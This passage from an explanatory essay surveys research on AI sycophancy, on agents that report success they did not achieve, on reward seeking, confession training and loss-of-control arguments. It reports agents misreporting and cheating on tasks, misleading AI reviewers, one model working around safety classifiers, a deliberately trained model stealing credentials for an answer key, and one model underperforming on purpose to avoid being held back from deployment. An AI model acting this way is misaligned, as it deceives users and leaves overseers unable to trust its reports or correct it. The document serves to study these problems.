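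The 63.7% also overstates the sycophancy, because it includes questions that the models would have got wrong anyway. Approval training can't explain all of the agreement either, because every model in the study agreed at least 46.6% of the time, including OPT and Pythia, which only predict text and had no approval training.

Newer models respond much more to the quality of the source. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, tested Claude Opus 5, Claude Sonnet 5 and two GPT-5.6 models. They kept only questions the models answered correctly, then added a sentence endorsing a plausible wrong option. The sentence came from the user, a friend, a professor, a textbook, several sources that agreed, or a lookup tool.

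The models followed false claims from every kind of source, but they followed credible outside sources far more often than they followed users. They also followed a source more often as its stated accuracy rose from 20% to 50% and 90%. When a user and a more credible source backed different wrong answers, models that changed their answer usually sided with the source. This is hard to explain as an attempt to please the user, because siding with the source means telling the user they are wrong.

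Models still followed an unsupported claim more often when it came from the user than when it came from a neutral third party. This agrees with Wang and colleagues' result, and an effect of approval training would most likely show up in this difference. But the difference could also reflect a reasonable assumption that the user has thought about the question more than a passing acquaintance has.

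### Changing who reads the answer

Shapira and colleagues also separated the user's role as a source from their role as an audience. In one version of the prompt, the user would see the answer and could respond, while in the other, only a private grader would see it. A model that was withholding the truth to please the user should have answered more accurately for the private grader. The user's mistake moved answers by a similar amount in both versions.

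The researchers checked whether the models had ignored the instructions about the audience. They asked the models who would see the reply, and also gave them a separate choice in which the option that earned more points depended on whether the user would receive the reply.

The result is evidence against withholding that depends on who is reading, but it does not rule out withholding from habit. A model that had learned to agree with users might agree no matter who was reading, even while it represented the right answer. Both versions also told the model that only factual correctness affected its score, which may have removed any reason to please the user even when the user could see the reply.

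The same paper shows why the difference matters to developers in practice. Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 did so 78% of the time, which makes Opus look far less sycophantic. But when the suggestion came from a credible source, the rates were 27% and 98%. For half of the questions in this comparison, the model's first answer was wrong and the suggestion was right, so Opus was also much worse at accepting corrections. Telling models not to defer to users also made them less responsive to reliable sources.

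### Looking for the missing answer inside

If a model withholds the right answer, researchers should be able to find it in the model's activations. Wang and colleagues used the logit lens, which converts the activity at each layer into the answer the model would give if it stopped there. In Llama 3.1 8B, the early layers favoured neither answer. When the prompt contained no user opinion, a preference for the correct option grew from about layer 16. When the user gave an opinion, the model never formed a strong preference for the correct option, and the user's answer dominated from about layer 19.

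In Wang and colleagues' measurements, the model never developed a preference for the right answer. This fits a model that updated its view, or never assessed the question, better than it fits their description of an override of learned knowledge, which suggests that the model reaches the truth and then suppresses it. However, the logit lens only shows what the model is on course to say, so the right answer could still be present in some other form.

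A truth probe is a classifier that tries to tell from a model's internal activations whether a statement is true. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, asked Llama 3.3 70B science and mathematics questions, first neutrally and then with a biography of an expert user, such as someone with a doctorate in mathematics, who believed a particular answer. If the model changed its answer to match the user's, they labelled the new answer a sycophantic lie. Probes trained on ordinary true and false statements scored only about 55% at detecting these lies, barely better than chance. A probe trained on all the kinds of truth and lying in the study, including sycophantic answers, did very well.

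Ying and colleagues conclude that chat models represent when they are being sycophantic, but differently from how they represent other falsehoods. They also found that ordinary truth probes worked better on sycophantic answers before chat training (74%) than after it (62% for the 70B model and 59% for an 8B one). But the model may have believed the expert. It would then represent its new answer as true, and a truth probe would have nothing to detect. Calling that answer a lie assumes that the model still believed its neutral answer after a mathematician had disagreed with it. A probe trained on sycophantic answers might detect only that the model had changed its answer.

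*The Hypocrisy Gap* (2026) makes a more direct comparison by training a truth probe on neutral prompts and measuring how far its reading differs from the answer the model gives under pressure. This gap identified sycophantic answers with a score of 73% in a small Gemma model, but only 59% in Llama 3.1 8B and 55% in a small Qwen model. The Gemma model may therefore have something like a withheld answer, but there is little sign of one in the other two.

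*Sycophantic Anchors* (2026) reports that activations in reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps, predict how strongly the model leans towards the user's wrong answer at each step. In the best case, they explain 74% of the variation. The paper suggests that the model is actively suppressing the correct answer, but a model that was gradually changing its assessment would presumably show the same pattern.

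Shapira and colleagues used 512 sycophantic answers from each of two small open models to find the weights that contributed most to such answers, then set 1,000 of these weights, out of billions, to zero. Llama 3.1 8B then gave in to users on 37.5% of new questions, down from 57.4%. Zeroing a similar set of random weights had no effect.

The change also made the model less responsive to corrections. When a reliable source gave the right answer to a question Llama had got wrong, the model's log-odds moved towards that answer by 2.86, compared with 6.14 before the change. When the researchers repeated the search using only claims from reliable sources, about a third of the selected weights matched those from the sycophancy search. Two sycophancy searches with different examples typically shared 70–85% of their weights, so sycophancy and accepting corrections overlap only partly.

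For factual questions, the best-supported explanation is that the model updates toward the user's view, though it gives that view somewhat more weight than the evidence clearly justifies. Particular models may still withhold the right answer. To show this, researchers would have to find that a model still represents the right answer while agreeing with the user, and that altering this representation changes what the model says.

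### Praise, comfort and opinion

Most of these experiments use questions with one right answer, but much sycophancy doesn't involve such questions. *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?* (Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 70 papers and sorted the behaviours in two ways. Sycophancy can concern the user's *position*, such as a factual claim or opinion, or the user as a *person*, including their abilities and feelings. It can also be explicit, like praise, or implicit, like leaving out a criticism. Forty-four papers covered explicit agreement with a checkable error, but only one covered implicit deference to the user's abilities or status, such as lowering standards for their work.

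Ye and colleagues also surveyed 106 experts, of whom 94.3% agreed that sycophancy is a significant problem in current AI systems. The experts broadly agreed that sycophancy includes open flattery and favouring a user's position, even through selective framing, but they disagreed about softened feedback and a deferential tone. Test results depend on which behaviour is measured. Google's Gemini ranks as the most sycophantic model tested on a benchmark that measures whether models give in to factual rebuttals, but as the least sycophantic on one that covers personal advice.

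Flattery need not be false. In an example from *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025), a user correctly believes that 18 − 12 = 6, and the model gives the same answer after silly praise for a "truly insightful question". *Alignment Without Understanding* (Du, Xie and colleagues, 2025), a communication research paper, treats flattery as related to deception but distinct from it, because a flatterer can exaggerate real strengths and play down faults. It also distinguishes human flattery, which is deliberate, from AI flattery, which it attributes to training and design.

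When a question has no right answer, researchers need another baseline for measuring sycophancy. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) used other people's responses and found that 11 models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. This doesn't show that the models were withholding a negative judgment.

Different kinds of sycophancy may not have the same cause. Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs*, trained one probe on models giving in about facts and another on models abandoning neutrality to endorse an opinion. Each probe worked well on the other kind in Gemma 3 12B (87% and 91%) but much less well in Llama 3.1 8B (61% and 70%). The weights that Shapira and colleagues removed had no consistent effect on excessive praise or social validation,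 so their case for updating applies to facts and may not extend to flattery.

### The GPT-4o update

The flattery in OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o was mostly of this social kind. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first account, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and called the model's answers "overly supportive but disingenuous". "Disingenuous" suggests that the model withheld a truth it had, but neither this account nor the longer one that followed describes a test of what the model represented.

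In the longer account, OpenAI explains how the update passed its checks. The new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks was one of several changes, including better use of memory and fresher data, and each had looked beneficial alone. The combined model's results on the company's standard tests generally looked good, but none of the launch tests measured sycophancy. In an A/B test, the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it.

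That last test was weaker evidence than it appeared. OpenAI's A/B tests rely partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks that the update had added to training. If flattery drew more thumbs-up clicks in training, it would probably do so in the test too. The flattery could therefore hide the problem from the developer in the same way it hid it from users, who had little reason to complain about a pleasant answer.

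Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style, though none explicitly reported sycophancy. OpenAI launched the update despite these impressions because the numbers were good and users had responded well. It later called this the wrong decision.

The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. OpenAI watched early use and feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday it was clear something was wrong. Late that night, the company changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

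Neither account mentions the model resisting. The fault got past OpenAI's tests, but once people recognised it, the company could reverse it within days because it still had the earlier version and the authority to restore it. OpenAI then began adding sycophancy tests to its launch process. It also committed to blocking future launches over problems like this one, even when the A/B tests look good.

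## Agents that report success they did not achieve

When a model answers a factual question wrongly, the user can see the answer and look it up. But an agent may spend hours running commands and editing files, and the user may read only the short message at the end. In an April 2026 essay for Redwood Research, Ryan Greenblatt describes many ways such messages misled him while he worked with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6.

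On large tasks with loose instructions, Opus 4.5 fairly consistently left parts undone and then declared the task finished. Its closing message typically listed everything it had done, sometimes with tick marks, and left out or played down the rest. When Greenblatt once asked it to reproduce a published result about language models and try some variations, it often skipped substantial parts without mentioning them. It tended to skip the difficult parts, where it was likely to fail and a program could not easily check the work.

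The failed setup script was a simple case of this. On harder tasks, Greenblatt also saw outright cheating. An agent building a software exploit may reasonably simulate some stages of the attack while it works on others, but some agents presented mostly simulated results as a complete success. On certain kinds of very hard task, Opus 4.6 cheated well over half the time. Greenblatt almost never saw an agent volunteer that it might have done a job badly.

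These are one expert user's impressions, and they are unusual because Greenblatt often left agents running unattended for long periods on work that was hard to check and near the limit of their abilities. He expects people who work closely with an agent on ordinary programming to see less of this behaviour. Anthropic has since replaced both models with newer ones, and he thought the behaviour would probably decrease a lot within a year.

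### A refactoring that left the old code running

In his most detailed example, Greenblatt asked Opus 4.5 to convert Python code to "async", a style in which a program can pause one operation and run another. He also wanted to be able to interrupt the program at various points. The agent wrote a plan that covered the changes and the need to test them.

It then added async versions of most of the functions but left the program calling the old ones. It built none of the interruptions and tested nothing. The existing tests still passed because they ran the old code, which the agent had not changed.

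In its closing message, the agent called this an "additive approach" that kept the old versions for backward compatibility. This was literally true, since the agent had added functions and the old ones still worked. But a reader would conclude that the agent had done the conversion and had also taken care to preserve the old interface. Under Tarsney's audience-based definition, the message is deceptive if the code itself is part of the available information, though it might not be under a definition that requires a false statement.

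Greenblatt tried the program and it didn't work. When he asked how things worked, the agent's explanation didn't mention the missing parts. When he asked whether it had actually implemented the refactor, it said it hadn't. He then told it to remove the old functions and make everything async. It did some of this and again didn't mention the rest. He had to prompt it several more times to check whether it had finished.

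Greenblatt suspects that the tests were part of the problem. They called the old functions, and training may have punished agents both for editing existing tests and for making them fail. Moving the tests to the new code would also have shown whether it worked. The agent may therefore have lacked skill or followed habits that make sense elsewhere. Neither explanation excuses the report, because the agent could easily have written that the program still used the old functions.

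### Write-ups that mislead AI reviewers

A user who can't check everything may ask a second AI to do it. Greenblatt found that AI reviewers assessed fairly simple work reasonably well if he told them to be critical and not to trust existing write-ups, but they did worse on the work he most needed checked. Some write-ups misled reviewers into believing that an agent had succeeded, occasionally even when he had told the reviewer to look for the exact kind of cheating that had occurred. Agents that launched their own reviewers sometimes gave them instructions that made the review gentler.

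In one case, several agents had worked in parallel on raising a score, and Greenblatt asked another model to merge their approaches and describe the differences. One approach had scored high by blatantly cheating. A careful reader could have worked this out from the merging model's summary, but the model didn't flag the problem, and Greenblatt wasted time having it combine and tune the results. When he asked about cheating, the model immediately confirmed it.

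The merging model had not cheated, so it had no failure of its own to hide. Greenblatt attributes such lapses to a mix of gullible reviewers and misleading write-ups. He also found that reviewers' ratings could be a surprisingly poor measure of real progress, partly because runs that cheated looked better despite accomplishing less.

### What the answer to a direct question shows

In Greenblatt's account, when he asked agents that had falsely reported success whether they had completed the full instructions, they typically answered at once that they hadn't. Another agent had built a set of test questions in which the wording of each question gave away part of the answer. When asked to show some of the data, it displayed a tidy sample and mentioned no problem, but when asked whether there were any issues, it spotted the flaw immediately.

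This counts against the idea that the agents couldn't tell their claims were false. It also shows that they didn't defend those claims, as someone hiding a failure for gain might. But like the setup script, it doesn't show that an agent had the failure "in mind" when it wrote the report. When Opus 4.5 agreed that it had been looking for an excuse to stop, Greenblatt thought this was only slightly better evidence than another AI's reading of the same transcript.

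Two controls would help. One is to give the transcript to a model that didn't do the work and ask it the same question. If that model identifies the failure just as well, the agent's admission shows only that the failure is visible in the transcript. The other is to ask agents that did finish. Greenblatt noticed that asking an AI to look for issues sometimes hinted that there was one, and once the AI kept asking him where the issue was when nothing was wrong. If "did you finish?" works the same way, some agents will deny finishing work that they completed.

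Anthropic had a similar difficulty when it investigated cybersecurity tests in which its models had attacked real systems. It first reported that the models had believed they were in a simulation, but later regretted relying on their stated beliefs. Claude Mythos 5 gave inconsistent answers to follow-up questions, and admitted possible harm more readily when told that no outside observer would see its answer.

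Greenblatt's evidence for concealment is stronger where an agent had to make a specific claim. One of his agents could stop only by writing a sentence to the effect that it had thoroughly completed the task and worked through a checklist. It sometimes wrote this when it was false, which he calls clearly a lie. Elsewhere he writes that he hasn't seen Anthropic's models lie in a direct and obviously intentional way. Both statements can be right, because the agent had no other way to stop and may have written the false sentence to exit rather than to deceive.

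### Measured rates

Greenblatt gives few numbers, and other people's measurements vary with the test. Yang and colleagues' figure of 37% covers any false or unsupported claim in a coding agent's report, including small ones. Anthropic tests something narrower by asking a model to summarise a coding session in which tests fail and features are missing. Digital Applied (2026), a website that went through the company's June 2026 system card, lists how often each model's summary was dishonest:

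| Model | Dishonest summaries |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 65.2% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 4.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3.7% |

This is a large improvement, and it fits other evidence. *Claude Opus 4.8 The System Card*, a review of the document in which the developer reports its tests of that model, also singles out honesty in agents' work as an area of particular progress. The models that Greenblatt complained about came before Opus 4.8.

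The test may still make the newer models look better than they are. The model summarises a session that already contains the failures, whereas Greenblatt's agents had produced their own failures over hours of work. He also warns that developers improve their models against the measures they have, and that a fixed set of tasks gets easier as models get better. Easier tasks may reveal less overselling, which was most common near the limit of a model's ability.

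The same June card supports this worry. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are two configurations of one model (Anthropic, 2026). *Mythos 5 Failure Log* (2026) reports that Anthropic examined 886 real sessions inside the company and found that Mythos 5 repeatedly skipped checks that would have taken almost no effort and presented guesses as facts. It does not follow from the number of sessions examined how often these failures occurred. Even so, a model can do well when summarising a failed session and still overstate what it knows in daily work.

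Other tests measure cheating instead of reporting. Greenblatt cites Anthropic's figures for Mythos Preview, an earlier model, which cheated on about 20% of impossible tasks even when clearly instructed not to. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) gave 13 leading models long tasks with tempting shortcuts, such as skipping a verification step. If an agent takes a shortcut and says so, it has cheated without misleading anyone, so these rates can't stand in for rates of false reports. They do show how often agents have cheating to report. In *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, Rogero (2026) concludes from recent evidence that more capable models cheat in more sophisticated ways, which would presumably make unreported cheating harder to find.

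Developers' statements about the models of September 2026 are more general. Anthropic found no long-term strategic deception when it monitored Mythos 5.1, but judged it less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models. It more often followed instructions to assert things it knew to be false, if it judged them fairly harmless. Following such instructions is different from falsely reporting success unprompted. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 The System Card*, a review, notes that Mythos 5.1 also worked around safety classifiers to complete tasks. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that a lack of observed failures doesn't establish that the model is reliable across settings.

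### Four explanations

An agent might report false success because it lacks skill, learned the habit in training, reasons its way to a convenient conclusion, or is trying to appear successful, and each explanation leads to different predictions.

| Explanation | When someone asks directly | Where false reports appear | If the agent's beliefs about its grader change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lack of skill | It often repeats the mistake | In both directions, so it also reports finished work as unfinished | Little change |
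| Learned habit | It admits the failure | In situations that resemble training, even where they earn nothing | Little change |
| Motivated reasoning | It admits the failure or offers an excuse | Alongside justifications that a fresh reader finds weak | Little change, unless a different conclusion becomes convenient |
| Pursuit of apparent success or reward | It admits the failure if honesty now looks better | Wherever it expects the failure to escape notice | The reports change too |

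Lack of skill explains some of what Greenblatt saw. Opus 4.5 tended to stop early as it approached its context limit of 200,000 tokens. Opus 4.6 had a limit of a million and left tasks badly unfinished much less often. Greenblatt thinks the longer context accounts for most of that improvement. But if poor judgment were the only cause, some errors should make the agent look worse than it is. His agents did sometimes wrongly call a difficult task impossible, but even then they blamed something outside their control.

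The early stopping also looks like a habit. If training penalised long answers or agents that ran out of room, stopping early would have earned more reward. An agent can learn this habit without any notion of a grader. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, give the similar example of a model that always marks difficult tests to be skipped.

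A fixed habit doesn't easily explain how inventive the excuses were. When Greenblatt told agents to work thoroughly, they cited time limits that didn't exist. When an AI reviewer pointed out missing work, they called it a documented limitation or left it for the future. They conceded much more readily when a human user even hinted that something needed doing. Perhaps they had learned different habits for different audiences, or the excuses came from reasoning already biased towards stopping.

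Greenblatt's own explanation, which he combines with the others, is *apparent-success-seeking*, a fairly general tendency to look as if one has performed well, possibly at the expense of other aims. He thinks it is mostly a jumble of motives that did well in training, and that it works more through "subconscious" drives and motivated reasoning than through deliberate planning. He blames training that did a poor job of grading hard-to-check work.

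One commenter on the essay thinks that talk of subconscious drives understates the case. On this view, everything Greenblatt describes fits AIs that are trying as hard as they can to do what training would have rewarded. They might want the reward itself or want to produce convincing work. The AIs' frank answers to pointed questions don't refute this, because training probably rewards honesty once a user has asked such a question. Greenblatt and the commenter agree about most of the behaviour but differ over how unified its cause is.

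### Reasoning that favours the trained answer

Motivated reasoning starts from a conclusion and looks for support. Howe and Carroll (2025) showed in *The Ends Justify the Thoughts* that reinforcement learning can produce it in a small model, Llama 3 8B. They rewarded the model for one kind of behaviour, such as complying with harmful requests or recommending the riskier of two options. Then they gave it written principles that called for the opposite and had it reason before answering.

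As training went on, the model followed the principles less and produced more strained arguments for ignoring them. In one case, it argued that a racist essay would be good for society because the anger it caused would raise awareness of racism. The effect appeared in all five settings, including harmless ones such as choosing between a small payment now and a larger one later. Models trained to prefer either safe or risky options found reasons to reject the other kind.

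A larger model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, scored the reasoning from 1 (genuine) to 5 (fully motivated). Its score matched a human author's exactly on 27 of 50 examples and came within one point on 46.

Howe and Carroll also tested whether the reasoning could fool a monitor. They used an untrained copy of Llama 3 8B to judge whether answers obeyed the principles. In a growing number of cases, the monitor caught a violation when it saw only the answer but approved the same answer when it also saw the reasoning. With Gemini as the monitor, this happened in at most two of about 60 cases. This resembles Greenblatt's trouble with reviewers, and it can happen even when the written reasoning is a faithful record of how the model reached its answer, because a record of a one-sided process can still mislead the reader.

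The experiment is limited as an explanation of false reports because the model was breaking instructions rather than describing finished work. The researchers also created the conflict on purpose. In four of the five settings, their prompt asked the model what it thought the right answer was before it considered the principles, which invites rationalisation. With a more natural prompt, motivated reasoning usually still increased, though less smoothly.

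In its investigation, Anthropic found evidence of the problem in much larger models and called it biased reasoning. During one incident, Mythos 5 kept describing the real internet as a simulation. Separate copies of the model that saw the same outputs without the earlier context were much more likely to recognise a real system. So the model could interpret the evidence correctly but tended not to while pursuing the task. This comparison is close to the control that Greenblatt's cases lack.

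But Anthropic found no single cause. Biased reasoning did not become more common during reinforcement learning, and it was least common in two of the company's newest models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Reinforcement learning can therefore, but does not necessarily, produce motivated reasoning when it rewards something that later instructions forbid.

### Pursuing the grader's approval

To separate a habit from the pursuit of reward, researchers can change what a model believes its grader wants. Højmark and colleagues, from OpenAI and the evaluation group Apollo Research, did this by training two copies of a model on invented articles and textbooks. For one copy, the documents implied that graders reward a certain coding style, $f$, while the developer prefers the opposite. For the other copy, they implied the reverse. The researchers then measured how often each copy used the style:

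$$\text{grader gap} = \text{rate of } f \text{ when the grader wants it} - \text{rate of } f \text{ when the developer wants it}$$

If the first copy used the style 80% of the time and the second 30%, the gap would be 50 points in the grader's favour. A model with a fixed habit would have a gap near zero, because both copies would use the style about equally often. As a check, the researchers measured a model that Redwood Research had trained to cheat. Its average gap on one coding style was 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified version.

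They then applied the test to several stages of a training run for OpenAI's o3 model, before any safety training. The gap grew from the early stages to the late ones, while similar gaps between other authorities, such as the user and the developer, stayed small. Honesty also depended on what the model believed graders reward. In one test, the model had to promise not to use a forbidden tool and then could not finish the task without it. This belief affected whether the model kept its promise much more in the late version than in the early one.

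This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can make a model's honesty depend on what it expects will be rewarded. It supports the commenter's claim about that version of o3, but doesn't establish whether the claim holds for Opus 4.5 or 4.6, which have a different developer and went through safety training.

*Training a misaligned reward seeker* (Qi, Wright and colleagues, 2026) describes a more extreme case. The Anthropic researchers trained a model, Hacker-Opus, on 80 of the company's training environments in which they knew it could cheat. They called it a "reward-on-the-episode seeker", meaning that it pursued a high score on its current attempt at a task (the "episode"), with no sign of a longer plan. In simulations, it stole credentials and attacked outside systems to get an answer key. Before this training, the model never launched unauthorised attacks. Where there was no clear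 grader, or no reward for misbehaving, Hacker-Opus seemed well behaved, and ordinary alignment tests barely distinguished it from an aligned model.

According to Naboulsi's account of the researchers' full report, 27% of Hacker-Opus's episodes were flagged for "grader sycophancy", one of several patterns in the model's reasoning about its score. This figure is sometimes cited in discussions of the model, but it is not a rate of false reports. It also doesn't show how often released models behave this way, because Anthropic built Hacker-Opus to study what happens when cheating goes unchecked.

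Habits and motivated reasoning probably explain most of the false reports from the models Greenblatt used, with lack of skill adding more on the hardest tasks. His observations can't rule out a more unified pursuit of approval. All of these causes except lack of skill could produce passive deception, depending on what training rewarded.

### Training a model to confess

If agents usually admit a failure when asked, a developer could ask every time and reward honest answers. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a way to do this. After giving its main answer, the model receives a further instruction to write a confession. It lists every instruction the answer should have followed, assesses whether the answer followed each one, and notes anything it was unsure about. This amounts to asking Greenblatt's direct question about each instruction.

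A separate reward model scores only the honesty of the confession, and that score never affects the reward for the main answer. A model that cheats on the task and then admits it keeps any reward it got by cheating and is also rewarded for admitting it.

OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking this way and tested it in situations designed to provoke misbehaviour. Averaged over these tests, the chance that the model broke an instruction and failed to confess was 4.4%. That appears to be a share of all cases, so the share of failures that went unconfessed would be higher. For example, if the model broke instructions 20% of the time, it would have left 22% of its failures unconfessed.

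Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* that a model can usually earn the confession reward more easily by being honest than by fooling the confession grader. Suppose a programming task is so hard that an honest attempt has a 10% chance of passing, while a trick has a 50% chance of fooling the task grader. Training will favour the trick. A lie in the confession might also have a 50% chance of success, but the model can instead point to the trick it used. If the confession grader can verify this more than half the time, honesty earns more reward on average.

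OpenAI tested the idea on a task that required writing sentences of specified lengths, using a deliberately weak grader that was bad at counting words. In one example, the model reasoned that it would have trouble hitting the exact counts and should approximate. It then labelled each sentence with the required number, as if it had succeeded. The grader wrongly passed such deceptive answers more often as training went on. The same grader also scored the model's confessions, yet these became more accurate, and the model eventually confessed to nearly all of its failures.

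That example is better evidence of concealment than the failed setup script, because the model wrote down its doubt before it gave the misleading answer. But it is also an unusually easy case for confession, because even a weak grader can count the words once someone points out which sentence is wrong. If a research agent admits that its main conclusion rests on a poor assumption, the grader may find the admission as hard to judge as the research itself.

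Barak and colleagues later compared confessions before and after a newer version of the training. When the model had misbehaved, training made it more likely to declare a failure outright instead of saying it was unsure. One test seemed to show the opposite. In that test, the model had deliberately answered badly because a high score would have stopped its deployment. It often admitted to submitting wrong answers but didn't explain why.

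Almost all of the missed confessions came from confusion, where the instructions were ambiguous or the model hadn't realised it had made a mistake. More honesty can't fix this, because the training rewards a model for faithfully reporting its own assessment, even if that assessment is wrong. If the refactoring agent had taken the passing tests as proof that the new code worked, it could have sincerely said so. The confession grader might well have accepted the claim, because it has no independent record of what happened.

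Motivated reasoning falls in between. A model that has reasoned its way to concluding that a requirement didn't apply may leave it out of the confession, although having to list every instruction makes that harder. Barak and colleagues add that a model might confess honestly to what people ask about but not to problems they didn't think of. Confessions also don't prevent the original failure. OpenAI describes the method as a proof of concept and tried it only at a small scale.

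### Countermeasures without retraining

Greenblatt couldn't retrain Claude, so he changed the way he used it. Telling agents to overcome their bias towards stopping early often had no effect. A checklist before exit and a required review by another AI both helped, but he had to keep closing loopholes. Agents would fix a few items and skip the rest, or document a problem instead of solving it. If he gave them a budget, they used it as a reason to stop. He also had a separate planning agent split the work into smaller tasks, check the results and assign anything missing to a new agent.

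This mostly worked for unfinished tasks, but it made the agents slower and their output more bloated. With Opus 4.6, a very thorough checklist did more harm than good because the agent spent too long going through it.

Greenblatt estimates that where the problems were worst, measures he had tailored to them resolved about 80% of one aspect and 50% of another. These are rough judgments from experience, and he doesn't specify the two aspects. He thinks a general-purpose version that no one adjusted to each problem would have done worse.

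He also noticed that reviewers judged a project's quality somewhat less accurately when the system running it had already used regular reviews to decide what to work on. The reviewer's verdict had become another proxy for quality, and the agents' work had begun to fit it.

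## The argument that only a resisting AI can escape correction

OpenAI withdrew its flattering GPT-4o update within days, and Greenblatt's agents usually admitted their failures when he asked. Cases like these suggest that hidden failures are a manageable problem as long as the system doesn't fight back. Written out in full, the reasoning is:

1. Proxy failures produce evidence that people can notice.
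2. People who notice a failure will correct the system.
3. Only a system that works against correction can break this chain.
4. Proxy failure alone does not produce such a system.

Therefore, proxy failure alone does not lead to a catastrophe that people cannot correct.

This argument is a reconstruction, and the writers who come closest to it each rely on only part of it. Its conclusion is fairly modest, because it would hold even if a proxy failure did a great deal of damage, as long as people could eventually correct the system.

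Premises 1 and 2 do not establish that people will notice the evidence available to them. Both can be true even if nobody opens a log full of error messages and the failure goes uncorrected. Premise 3 therefore has to rule out every other reason why people might miss a failure, such as haste, misplaced trust or the effort of checking.

### Who relies on it

In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor come close to stating premises 1 and 2. They respond to a thought experiment in which an AI told to make paperclips takes over the world's resources to make more of them. They argue that organisations test a system on less critical work before trusting it with important decisions, and that a system this literal-minded would fail those tests. If a robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible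 broke traffic laws or tried to steal the paperclips, they write, the result would be "immediate shutdown and redesign".

A robot that bought the wrong paperclips and reported that the shop had no others would be harder to catch than one that stole paperclips, because theft is easy to notice.

Narayanan and Kapoor don't state premise 3 or 4. They call deception "a mere engineering problem, albeit an important one" because developers can examine a system's internals, use other AI systems to detect deception, and add safeguards outside the model. On their view, people could probably correct even a system that was hiding its aims. Their optimism therefore doesn't depend on distinguishing systems that resist from systems that don't.

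The distinction between AI that resists correction and AI that doesn't matters more to some authors who worry about catastrophe. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, contrasts AI systems that seek power with plane crashes and nuclear meltdowns, whose damage he calls passive. Nuclear contamination is hard to clean up, but it isn't *trying* to spread or to avoid being cleaned up. A capable AI system with the wrong objectives might try to stop people from correcting it, because keeping power would help it achieve almost any objective. Carlsmith put the chance of an existential catastrophe of this kind by 2070 at about 5%, and later raised it to more than 10%.

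Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, similarly describe a system that resists as "qualitatively harder to recover from than one that merely behaves unpredictably", so they concentrated on power-seeking systems. They reviewed 19 studies of properties that could help a system escape control, such as self-preservation and strategic deception, and judged loss of control "weakly plausible". By this they mean that there is some evidence for it but that evidence has serious limitations, not that the risk is small.

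This is probably true, but erratic behaviour tends to attract attention. The comparison doesn't cover a system that fails steadily while appearing to work.

Neither Carlsmith nor Uuk and colleagues assert premise 3. Carlsmith says he is examining one version of the worry, not the only one, and Uuk and colleagues explicitly exclude loss of control without power-seeking. Their reasons for choosing a subject are not evidence that the cases they left out are safe.

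### Active and passive loss of control

The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), by 96 experts under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, defines control as the ability to oversee an AI system and to adjust or halt it if it behaves in unwanted ways. It distinguishes two ways of losing control.

In *passive* loss of control, people hand important decisions to AI systems and stop overseeing them properly. The decisions may be too fast, complex or opaque to check, or people may simply trust the systems. Competition can push companies and governments to delegate more than they would like. In *active* loss of control, the systems behave in ways that undermine control, for example by making themselves hard to shut down or hiding what they are doing from users.

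That last example makes it hard to classify an agent that falsely reports "done". The report defines deception by its effect on people's beliefs, so even passive deception could count as active loss of control. But if the user doesn't check because the agent usually seems reliable, the case also looks like passive loss of control. According to the report, these scenarios have no standard terminology.

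The next edition, the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, keeps the distinction but moves passive loss of control to a footnote, which refers readers to a section on human autonomy. The main discussion covers only active scenarios in which regaining control would be "extremely costly or impossible". These scenarios require systems that use advanced capabilities in sophisticated ways to undermine oversight. The report treats today's unintended behaviour separately, as a reliability problem.

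The loss-of-control section still includes approval training as a possible cause of misalignment, with an experiment on unintended sophistry as an example. The material on hidden failure without resistance is therefore spread over three parts of the report, which cover how the failure arises, the unreliable results it produces, and people's excessive trust in them.

*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) adopts the same definition to limit its subject to catastrophic risks, and bases its plans on the difference between "extremely costly" and "impossible". The argument's conclusion needs the same distinction, because a failure that people could eventually correct could still be extremely costly to correct.

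### Shutdown is only part of corrigibility

Researchers call a system corrigible if it cooperates with its developers' attempts to correct it. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, set out at least four conditions for this:

1. The system tolerates, and preferably assists, attempts to change it or turn it off.
2. It does not attempt to manipulate or deceive its programmers.
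3. It tends to repair safety measures that break, or at least tells the programmers about them.
4. It preserves people's ability to correct it, even when it modifies itself or creates new systems.

A system that shuts down on command but misleads its programmers therefore fails the test. Soares and colleagues also describe the AI of 2015 as correctable only "when a bug is discovered", which leaves open what happens to undiscovered bugs.

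They illustrate the difficulty with a small model. An agent takes an action $a$, and the programmers then either press a shutdown button or don't. The agent gets its ordinary score, $v(a)$, if they don't press it, and a fixed score, $c$, for shutting down if they do. Its expected score is

$$E(a) = P(\text{no press} \mid a)\,v(a) + P(\text{press} \mid a)\,c.$$

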